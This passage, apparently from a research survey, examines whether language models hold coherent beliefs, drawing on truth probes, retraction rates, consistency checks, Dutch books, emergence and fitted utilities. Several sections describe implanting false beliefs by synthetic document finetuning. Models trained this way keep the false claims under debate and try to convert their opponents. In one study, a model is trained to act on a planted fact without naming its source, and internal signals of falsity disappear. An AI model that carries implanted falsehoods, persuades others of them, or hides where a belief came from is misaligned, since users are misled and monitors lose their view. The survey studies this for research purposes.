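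The case for calling these states beliefs is incomplete by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. The probes were fitted separately for each domain, so the results don't establish uniformity across domains. Nobody altered the activations to see whether the answers would change, so the evidence that the model uses these states is only correlational.

### P-StaT and the retraction rate

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), also from Northeastern University, tests whether a model still accepts true statements when someone treats fictional or invented ones as true. Its method is called P-StaT, for Perturbation Stability of Truth. The first version was titled *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* and had different headline figures, so older summaries may be out of date.

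In the behavioural version, a model first judges whether a true statement is true, false or neither. The researchers then put 100 other statements in front of the question and ask again. These come either from well-known fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") or from a program that makes up names. The score is

retraction rate = (true statements accepted at first but no longer) / (true statements accepted at first)

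If a model accepts 200 true statements at first and only 110 of those after reading about invented cities, its retraction rate is 45%.

The researchers tested 21 models from 2024 and early 2025. The median retraction rate was 51% or 53% after invented statements about cities, depending on how the program made up the names. It was 27% after statements from fiction, or 17% when the researchers used only statements that are true within their story. For word definitions, the rates were 49% and 67% after invented statements, and 34% and 29% after fictional ones. The researchers conclude that unfamiliar material tends to destabilise a model's judgements more than familiar fiction does.

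It isn't clear that the models really lost half of their true beliefs after reading about made-up cities such as Norminsk. A long list of such cities may suggest that the question is about a made-up world, and "neither" would then be a sensible answer, but it counts as a retraction just as "false" does. Nine of the 21 models were also base models, which have had no training in following instructions. The type of statement does seem to matter, since the pattern was much the same with 20 or 50 statements, and when the comparison was with a list of true statements instead of no list. Breaking down the retractions into "false" and "neither" would help show what the models were doing.

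Some of the true statements were also debatable. Retractions often involved ambiguous names, such as placing Lima in the United States (Ohio also has a Lima), or borderline definitions, such as calling a violin a string.

The probe version gave much lower retraction rates, below 2% for cities, 4% for medical treatments and 8% for word definitions. In this version, the model never reads the fictional or invented statements as context. The researchers only relabel them as true when they train the probe, then apply the new probe to the same activations as before. The low rates show that the boundary between true and untrue statements barely depends on this choice of labels. They don't show that models keep their beliefs internally while their answers waver, because the probe version doesn't test what happens inside a model when it reads 100 invented statements.

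### When the belief is false

A stability score applies to whatever a model believes, including its mistakes. Dies and colleagues note that a wrong judgement would be very stable, but not reliable, if it resisted all counterevidence, and they advise against trying to maximise γ. Their second probe learned to classify "Given x, P" as false whenever P is false and x isn't, so false beliefs should usually score lower than true ones. If a false belief still scores high, the model probably represents it much as it represents facts, whatever statement comes before it, and the error is likely to be hard to correct.

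Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, created false beliefs to see how deeply a model can hold them. They define belief depth by whether the model applies the claim in related tasks, maintains it when scrutinized or challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents genuine knowledge. One of their false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. A model that believed this deeply would use the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and allow for hotter ovens when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs.

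They compared three ways of implanting a fact in Llama 3.3 70B: a persuasive system prompt, an editing method that changes specific associations in the network's parameters, and synthetic document finetuning. Synthetic document finetuning trains the model further on about 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the fact for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

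Editing did badly throughout. Prompting worked well in related tasks, but the models often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it. Finetuning produced the most persistent beliefs. The finetuned models usually kept the false claim over four rounds of debate and sometimes tried to convert their opponent. Telling them they had just been trained on something false had only a slight effect. A reasoning model trained this way didn't improve consistently when it thought for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. It rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early, which resembles the belief entrenchment that He and colleagues measured.

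These models would do very well on a test that counts only how often an answer changes under pressure. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text. Similarly, GPT-5.2 rejected its own proof step when asked about it separately. A belief should therefore be tested in more than one kind of task.

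An ordinary truth probe can't distinguish a claim that a model will maintain under pressure from one it will drop. In the same experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained such a probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted facts. For both the finetuned and the prompted models, the probe mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the real facts as false, but the prompted models dropped the implanted claims under pressure.

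Slocum and colleagues got better results with a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to tell false statements from true ones, testing each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes detected most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones, which were all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a false fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, however. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers suspect that the probes relied on this difference.

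Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the same effect without retraining a model for every new fact. They finetuned the small model Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document began with a tag stating its false fact. They then put a new false fact in the tag and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning its source. On simple questions, this "belief rate" rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts.

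Much of this increase may not be a change in belief. When the original model went along with a fact in the tag, it almost always mentioned the source, which made the answer count as a failure. A model that learned only to stop mentioning the source would score much higher. The new beliefs were also weaker under push-back than those implanted by training a model on a single fact.

In a further experiment, Sutradhar and Roger directly rewarded the model for acting on the fact and never naming the source. This raised the belief rate again on most tests, but as they point out, training a model on a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust. So they also checked whether words such as "false" or "wrong" were detectable in the model's activations while it answered. These words were detectable in the original model but hardly appeared in the trained models. This suggests that the trained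 models weren't internally representing the fact as false, at least not in a form this method can detect.

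## Do a model's answers fit together logically and probabilistically?

A model can answer each question the same way every time and still contradict itself, because two of its answers may conflict. Researchers can find such conflicts by asking related questions in separate sessions and comparing the answers, even when nobody knows the right ones. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who thinks Argentina has a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. At least one of these forecasts is wrong, however the tournament turns out.

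### Four logical checks

| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A statement and its negation have opposite truth values | "Yes" to "Is an albatross an organism?" and "yes" to "Is an albatross not an organism?" |
| Symmetry | If a relation works both ways, the order doesn't matter | "Yes" to "Is Ann a cousin of Ben?" and "no" to "Is Ben a cousin of Ann?" |
| Implication | Accepting a statement means accepting what follows from it | "Yes" to "Is this material iron?" and "no" to "Is this material metal?" |
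| Transitivity | If p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r | "Yes" to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?", and "no" to "Does a sparrow have feet?" |

The albatross and sparrow answers came from real models, Llama 2 70B and Macaw, both now old. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) cite these answers in their survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*.

The usual score is the share of applicable rules that the answers break. An implication applies only if the model accepts its premise. Suppose a test contains 50 implications, and a model accepts the premise in 20 of them but rejects the conclusion in 5 of those 20. Its violation rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%. A model that answered "no" to everything would never break an implication, because none would apply, though it would fail every negation check. Papers should therefore report the number of applicable rules alongside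 the rate.

Ordinary sentences don't always follow the rules of formal logic, so the person writing the test can also be at fault. It is sensible to say that a penguin is a bird, that birds fly, and that penguins don't. Cheng and colleagues give a doubtful example when they say that "if the match is struck, it will light" implies "if the match is struck and has been soaked in water, it will light". This is valid in textbook logic, but a test built on it would penalise a model for recognising that soaking a match can stop it from lighting.

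### The sure-loss bet

Probabilities allow finer checks than yes-or-no answers. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. A bettor who treated these as fair prices for bets that each pay 1 would be willing to buy both bets for a total of 1.10. Exactly one of them will pay out, so the bettor would lose 0.10 whatever the weather. If the probabilities added up to 0.90 instead, the bettor would be willing to sell both bets for 0.90, and would again lose 0.10 after paying out 1.

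A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone's own probabilities make look fair, but that together lose them money whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that, for a finite set of events, a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities break the laws of probability. Probabilities that obey these laws are called coherent, but they can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, point out that someone who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

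Doubling the stakes doubles the loss, so the size of a Dutch book is meaningful only if the stakes are limited. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) records only whether a Dutch book exists. Andrews and Sarkar limit the total stake to 1 and calculate the largest guaranteed profit. In the rain example, a stake of one half on each bet guarantees the largest profit, 0.05. This is also the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities, 0.55 and 0.45, each of which is 0.05 from the model's corresponding answer.

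### Forecasts without an answer key

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions about events that had not yet happened. The results are dated, but the method is still in use. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation should add up to 1, but in 11% of cases the sum was off by more than 0.2, which counts as a "strong" violation. The rate of strong violations was 59% for Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to that of B given A. That figure may exaggerate how much harder Bayes' rule is, because the score for that check is the square root of the error, so an error of 0.04, such as 0.30 against 0.26, already scores 0.2.

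They also reran the same questions as a baseline, and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations they got by paraphrasing. Even a very capable system can contradict itself without any randomness. The chess program Leela plays far better than any human, and Fluri and colleagues ran it deterministically. On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the position can't change who is winning. But in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, doing so moved Leela's evaluation by more than a quarter of its scale.

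Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this to ten checks with a common unit. They imagine a trader who bets against the model in a market where moving a price near 0 or 1 is worth more than moving it near one half, and they calculate the trader's guaranteed profit. For an event and its negation with probabilities a and b, this is

−2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

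Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give a score of about 0.01, which is the threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057, although their total is also 0.10 away from 1. This higher score seems right, because giving something a 1% chance when it should be 11% is a bigger mistake than being off by ten percentage points near 50%.

OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from forecasting websites and 52% of those based on news articles. It failed the paraphrase check about as often (56% and 53%), so many of its negation failures may have been due to variation between answers.

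Paleka and colleagues then compared each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A positive correlation means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Forecasting websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
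| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The first two rows may differ because a forecaster can pass some checks, but not others, by saying 50% to everything. Paleka and colleagues note that such a forecaster passes several checks, including negation. By the paper's definitions, it passes seven of the ten, but it fails the check in the first row because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

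The overall correlations are also less impressive than they look, since better models tend to be better at everything. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. A second violation score, based on standard deviations, had clearly higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66, but there were few forecasters.

If a developer has tuned a model on one consistency check, a good score on that check is poor evidence of coherence in general. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks a model several related questions, adjusts the forecasts until they agree, and returns the adjusted forecast. The system's forecasts became more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but not reliably on other checks, and they didn't reliably become more accurate. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to also consider the opposite question, strong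 negation violations fell from 11% to 3%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17%.

### A pull towards the middle

Some incoherence is systematic. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models, GPT-4 and three older or smaller ones, about pairs of events such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example

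P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The sums deviated from zero in a pattern already known from experiments on people. Sums with as many plus terms as minus terms averaged near zero, and each extra plus term raised the result.

This is what one would expect if every judgement were pulled towards one half. In a theory of human judgement called the Bayesian Sampler, a person imagines N cases, counts those in which the event happens, and adds β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures as a starting assumption. If the underlying probability is θ, the average judgement is

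(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. True probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 become 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the sum above is 0.10 instead of 0. The estimates for an event and its negation still add up to exactly 1 because their distortions cancel, so checking only negations would miss the problem. Zhu and Griffiths prefer this explanation for the models too, but acknowledge that their results fit equally well with a rival theory in which the imagined cases are misread at random.

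### Updating on evidence

Coherence also constrains how probabilities change. By Bayes' theorem, if evidence is four times as likely under one hypothesis as under another, it should multiply the odds in favour of the first by four. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), using sentences such as "My favourite author is Jane Austen". They measured how much more likely a model was to produce "I prefer reading social observers" after Austen's name than after Shakespeare's. Then they reversed the order and measured how far the remark about social observers moved the odds towards Austen. Their score, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, is the correlation between the logarithms of the expected and actual changes.

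The best score in their main results was 0.74, for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters. But that model's changes were on average about half the right size, so the odds roughly doubled where they should have quadrupled. The coefficient doesn't measure this, because a model whose changes were always half the right size would get a perfect 1. Imran and colleagues tested only small models that hadn't been trained as assistants, and they don't know whether the probability of a sentence is a good stand-in for a belief.

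Incoherent updating also exposes a forecaster to a sure loss. Suppose a forecaster's probability of rain is 70% now but will average 80% after the next weather report, which breaks the martingale principle. A trader who knows this can make a certain profit by betting with the forecaster before and after the report. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the largest guaranteed profit, as a fraction of initial wealth, to be D/(1 + D), where D is the gap between the two probabilities. In this example, that is about 9%.

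### How coherent are newer models?

Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a share and asked for the probability of each of 14 events, such as tomorrow's return falling in a given range. They asked each question in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. In other words, making the probabilities coherent would typically mean changing some of them by up to 0.2 percentage points for the first model and up to 20 for the second. The models' accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216 for all 15.

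Coherence also depended on the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when questions linked two shares or several days, and irrelevant details could increase its incoherence about tenfold. Coherence improved when the prompt showed how often past returns had fallen in each range. But it fell sharply when the prompt told the model to count these frequencies itself, start from them and then apply its judgement. Simply reporting the frequencies would have been perfectly coherent, so perhaps the model applied its judgement differently from question to question. Some of the profit must also come from random variation between sessions, since the temperature was 1 wherever the provider allowed it.

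Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separates unstable answers from inconsistent ones. In one of his questions, three newspapers have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Each paper is either careful or careless, and its record gives some idea of which. The correct probability that the plant will close is 0.307. A model can also get there indirectly, from the probability that one of the papers, the Gazette, is careful (0.258) and the probability of closure if it is careful (0.114) or careless (0.374):

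0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate session and compared the model's direct answer with its indirect one. He measured the gap in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. He put some questions in three wordings, counting variation in the gap between wordings as noise and the part that stayed the same as persistent incoherence. Averaging over three wordings leaves a third of the noise variance in the estimate of the persistent part, so he subtracted it.

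| Model | Average gap | Noise | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

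The first two models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, which is good enough for most purposes. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but more of Gemini's was persistent, so asking several times and averaging the answers would help GLM more. The persistent gaps are rough estimates from 83 comparisons. Opus's persistent gap could be as high as 0.14, so the table doesn't show that Opus is more coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol. Each wording was run only once, so the noise includes variation that would occur if the same wording were rerun.

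Longer reasoning didn't make answers more coherent. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, and when different wordings of a question led a model to reason for different lengths of time, its answers were no more coherent after longer reasoning. Within every model, answers with larger gaps between them tended to be further from the truth. Potash notes that this is partly inevitable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

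DeepSeek got one question wrong even though it gave correct values for the quantities needed to answer it. The question was how likely a battery from a test lab would be to keep most of its capacity if it were charged slowly. The lab had mostly used slow charging on batteries from an older production line, and among slowly charged batteries, those from the older line did much better than the newer ones. In separate sessions, DeepSeek gave the correct share of each production line and the correct success rates, which combine to give 0.605. When asked the question directly, it answered 0.6735, which is the success rate among the batteries that were actually charged slowly.

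### Giving an answer and endorsing it

GPT-5.2 rejected a step in its own proof when Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked about it separately. Researchers call this kind of mismatch a generator-validator gap. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) first defines a model as consistent if it says "yes" when asked whether its own answer is correct. A model that always says "yes" would get a perfect score under this definition, and the paper then refines it.

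The simple definition can also count sensible behaviour as inconsistent. Someone asked to predict the winner of a ten-horse race may name the favourite, then say "no" when asked whether that horse will win, because it has only a 25% chance. The first answer is a best guess, and the second is a judgement that the guess is more likely wrong than right. *RankAlign* (2025) avoids both problems by comparing scores over many possible answers. For a question such as what kind of thing a poodle is, it measures the correlation between the model's score for each answer when generating one and its score for "yes" when asked whether that answer is correct.

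The proof steps are harder to excuse, because a proof shouldn't contain guesses. Even so, a model's skill at judging answers is partly separate from its skill at producing them. *UQ* (2025) had models check answers written by other models and found that the better answerer isn't always the better judge. OpenAI's o3, for instance, was a better judge than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How much coherence is it fair to demand?

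A large set of beliefs can be too big to check for full coherence. Checking pairs isn't enough. For example, any two of the statements "the key is in the drawer or the coat", "the key isn't in the drawer" and "the key isn't in the coat" are compatible, but all three are not. A set of 100 yes-or-no statements has about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false. Clever methods can often avoid going through them all, but no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Andrews and Sarkar could check their events completely because four ranges of return on one day give only four outcomes, whereas the same ranges over 20 days would give more than a trillion.

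People's judgments aren't always coherent either. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge two events more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. A model may therefore be no worse than the person it replaces, though small errors matter more if a system combines thousands of the model's probabilities.

Some inconsistency is reasonable. In the preface paradox, which the philosopher David Makinson described in 1965, the author of a careful book believes every statement in it, but admits in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. These beliefs can't all be true. But if the book makes 300 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 5%. The author's probabilities are coherent, and the conflict appears only when the author turns them into yes-or-no beliefs.

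A model with coherent probabilities can still fail some logical checks. Suppose it says "yes" to whatever it considers more than 50% likely and "no" to whatever it considers less likely than that. It can never say "yes" to both a statement and its negation, or accept "this is iron" and reject "this is metal". But a conclusion that follows from two premises, each 60% likely, can be as little as 20% likely, so the model can reasonably accept both premises and reject the conclusion. This wouldn't explain a failure on the sparrow's feet, where a model should be nearly certain of both premises. For less certain subjects, a researcher should ask for probabilities before counting such a failure as a contradiction.

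## Does coherence emerge as models grow or as a conversation goes on?

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave nearly coherent probabilities in Potash's test. In an older test, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation sometimes didn't even come close to adding up to 1. The two tests used different questions, but some improvement is probably real. Saying that coherence has emerged could mean that it appeared abruptly once models reached a certain size, that it appeared although nobody trained for it, or that it builds up during a conversation, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

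### Jumps that come from the scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularized the claim that abilities emerge as models grow. A typical example was adding three-digit numbers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* recounts results from Deep Ganguli and colleagues in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of such sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

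Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring causes much of this effect. A sum counts as right only if every part of it is right. If a model gets each of L tokens right independently with probability p, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

For a five-token answer, raising per-token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts whole-answer accuracy from 3% to 17%, and raising p to 0.9 lifts it to 59%. Steady improvement on single tokens therefore looks like a sudden jump in accuracy on whole answers.

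The formula can also run backwards. If we treat a three-digit sum as three independent digits, the accuracies above imply these success rates for a single digit:

| Parameters | Whole sums right | Implied success per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The share of sums that are entirely correct rises by 21 points per tenfold increase in size between the first two models and by 64 points between the last two, which looks like a sudden jump in ability. The success rate per digit rises by 64 points per tenfold increase and then by 44, so its growth slows. These figures are rough, and digits aren't really independent because of carrying.

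Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four sizes of GPT-3. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they wrote more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. A model that is right once in 500 tries will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which other researchers had reported many emergent abilities. Over 92% of those reports relied on one of two scores, neither of which gives partial credit.

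*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* disputes the conclusion. One objection is that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic, since a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. That is true, but Schaeffer and colleagues only needed a score that rises in step with p. A stronger objection is that going from under 10% to nearly 100% is still a big jump. Someone who needs correct sums has little use for a model that gets most of the digits right. But the largest of the four models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested was 26 times the size of the next largest, so their results can't show whether accuracy jumped or climbed steeply between those sizes.

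Later experiments give better evidence for real jumps. According to the survey, Du and colleagues found them in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, even with scores that give partial credit. Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small networks 200 to 250 times at each size, with a different random seed each time. Near the size at which an ability appears, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned the task and one that had failed. The likelihood of success rose smoothly with size. So a single run can show a real jump even though size shifts the odds only gradually. A curve with one run per size therefore depends partly on luck, and developers rarely train a large model many times.

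Other results are mixed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores but still reports discontinuities. Sun and Wang, also in the survey, examined 1,186 publicly ranked models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of them. But pooling so many different models could hide jumps that happen at different sizes in different model families.

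These experiments measured skill at tasks, but the point about scoring applies to coherence too. Suppose a test counts a model as coherent on a topic only if ten rules all hold. If each rule holds independently with probability 0.8, the model passes on 11% of topics. At 0.9 it passes on 35%, and at 0.99 on 90%. Anyone who reports a jump in coherence should therefore also report how often models break each rule.

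### How much coherence comes free with accuracy?

A model that gets more answers right will contradict itself less, even if nothing ties its answers together. Suppose it judges a claim and its negation in separate sessions, and gets each one right independently with probability a. Its two answers fit together if both are right or both are wrong, which happens at a rate of

a² + (1 − a)²

This is 0.58 at a = 0.7 and 0.905 at a = 0.95. The second model is only better informed, but a chart of these figures would show coherence rising steeply between the two. Anyone who claims that coherence has emerged has to rule out this explanation first.

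Exceeding the formula's prediction isn't quite enough, because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model is always right on half the questions and guesses at random on the rest, with a 50% chance of being right. Its overall accuracy is 75%, so the formula predicts a consistency rate of 0.625. The true rate is 0.75, because its answers are always consistent on the first half and consistent half the time on the second. The excess comes entirely from the mixture of easy and hard questions.

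A more revealing measure is how often a model that gets a claim wrong also gets its negation wrong, in keeping with the first mistake. If errors are random slips, this happens at a rate of 1 − a, or 5% for the better-informed model. It happens half the time on questions where the model only guesses. A rate well above one half would mean that the model has some false views and answers both questions in line with them, a consistency that accuracy can't explain.

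There is already some sign that coherence can vary without a similar change in accuracy. The models that Andrews and Sarkar tested on share prices were almost equally accurate but differed widely in coherence.

### Preferences and the fitted utility model

Preferences make an interesting test because most have no right answer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The model had to reply with a single letter. They generally ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1, and put the outcomes in both orders.

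They then fitted a utility model to the choices. It gives each outcome o an average utility μ(o) and a variance σ²(o), and predicts that the language model will choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or 84%. The fit uses two numbers per outcome, 1,000 in all, while 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Predicting choices that weren't used in the fit is therefore a real achievement.

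The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models were also more decisive and less likely to have cyclic preferences, where they prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. These cycles fell below 1% in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge with scale.

The fall in cycles is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model chose by tossing a coin, 25% of triples would form a cycle. If it has one fixed ranking, and each choice independently follows that ranking with probability c, the rate is c(1 − c), which is 21% at c = 0.7, 9% at c = 0.9 and 1% at c = 0.99. So a small and a large model could have the same ranking, and the larger one would still produce fewer cycles if it made fewer random errors.

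Many of the comparisons must also have been easy. The outcomes include receiving $10, receiving $500,000 and an asteroid devastating the Earth. A model that understands these descriptions and has learned from human writing what people want can easily rank them. Part of the rise with capability may therefore be accuracy again, this time about ordinary human preferences. Repeating the analysis without the pairs on which nearly all people agree would show how much of the rise remains.

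The experiment also can't establish that nobody trained for this coherence. It tested chat models, which developers commonly tune with human feedback that rewards some answers over others. Such tuning might produce a consistent ranking as a by-product. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the rankings of larger models resemble each other because the models share training text. Testing the same models before and after tuning would help separate the effect of tuning from that of the training text.

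A ranking is more interesting if it also predicts what a model does without two labelled options to choose from. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility in over 60% of cases. This is decent evidence that the utilities capture more than a habit of answering A-or-B questions, but they still fail to predict many choices. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

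### What if the model doesn't have to choose?

Some of the choices depended on the order of the options. GPT-4o answered "A" when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, and again when the options were swapped. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering "A" as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't offer that option. They averaged over both orders, which counts such a case as a 50–50 preference, and the utility model then predicted choices much better.

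This supports the averaging, but not necessarily the interpretation. A plain bias towards the first option would produce the same pattern, since it would decide close choices and be outweighed by strong preferences. Such a bias could also hide a weak preference, which averaging would record as no preference. The difference hardly matters for clear preferences.

Forcing a choice is a bigger problem when the question is morally loaded. Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to calculate "exchange rates" between lives in different countries, and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries on two rating scales. One had four points, each favouring one side or the other, and the other added a midpoint for "No preference". On the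 four-point scale the model favoured some countries over others, as in the original study. On the five-point scale it chose the midpoint every time, so all 11 countries came out equal.

Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that such preferences depend largely on how the question is asked. It does show that the exchange rates don't describe how GPT-4o answers when it can treat lives equally. But if the model were indifferent, its forced choices should have averaged close to even, and they didn't. Training may also have taught it to pick the neutral answer to any question about the worth of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright. A small preference that appears only under a forced choice could still matter in a task that forces one, such as ranking applicants for aid, but neither experiment tested this.

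The two groups also seem to disagree about how robust the answers are. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages and across changes in spelling, phrasing and option labels. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions and either reversed the order of the answer choices or asked for the answer's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in human responses.

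Both results can be right. A correlation over outcomes that range from an asteroid strike to a free apartment will stay high even if many neighbouring outcomes swap places, whereas opinion surveys mostly cover matters on which the options are close. Mazeika and colleagues also required a choice between two options in every variation they tried, so their checks couldn't have revealed the effect of a neutral option.

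### Do larger models make more random mistakes?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reach a less tidy picture by studying errors. Their work, from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, divides a model's error into a constant part and a part that varies from run to run. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely single answers scatter around that average. The variance share, which Hägele and colleagues call "error-incoherence", is

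variance share = variance / (bias² + variance)

The share is 0 for a model that makes exactly the same mistake every time and 1 for a model whose mistakes average out completely.

Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when its bias and variance both fall. Suppose the right answer is 1, and a model's answers average 0.8 with a variance of 0.01. Its bias² is 0.04, its total error is 0.05, and its variance share is 20%. A better model averages 0.9 with a variance of 0.0075. Its bias² is 0.01 and its total error is 0.0175, but its variance share is 43%, so by this measure its errors are more than twice as incoherent.

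Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, usually at least 30 times per question. The tasks included two multiple-choice exams (MMLU and the harder GPQA), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. On the exams, they changed the worked examples in the prompt between runs, so the variance in those results includes some sensitivity to the prompt.

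Hägele and colleagues found a higher variance share on questions that took more reasoning, in every setting they tried. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on LessWrong, objects that sorting questions by reasoning length does not establish the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that questions that take more reasoning are also harder, so they split each question's runs at that question's median reasoning length. The longer runs had similar accuracy but still had a clearly higher variance share.

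That comparison removes differences between questions, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered answers, because a run that takes a wrong turn early may become both long and erratic. Another of their experiments favours this explanation. If length itself were the problem, giving the models a larger reasoning budget should have raised the variance share, but it fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

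The effect of model size depends on how hard the question is. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had a lower variance share. On the hardest ones, the share stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate for all groups of questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones, as in the worked example. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a mathematical function, and bias again fell faster than variance as the networks grew.

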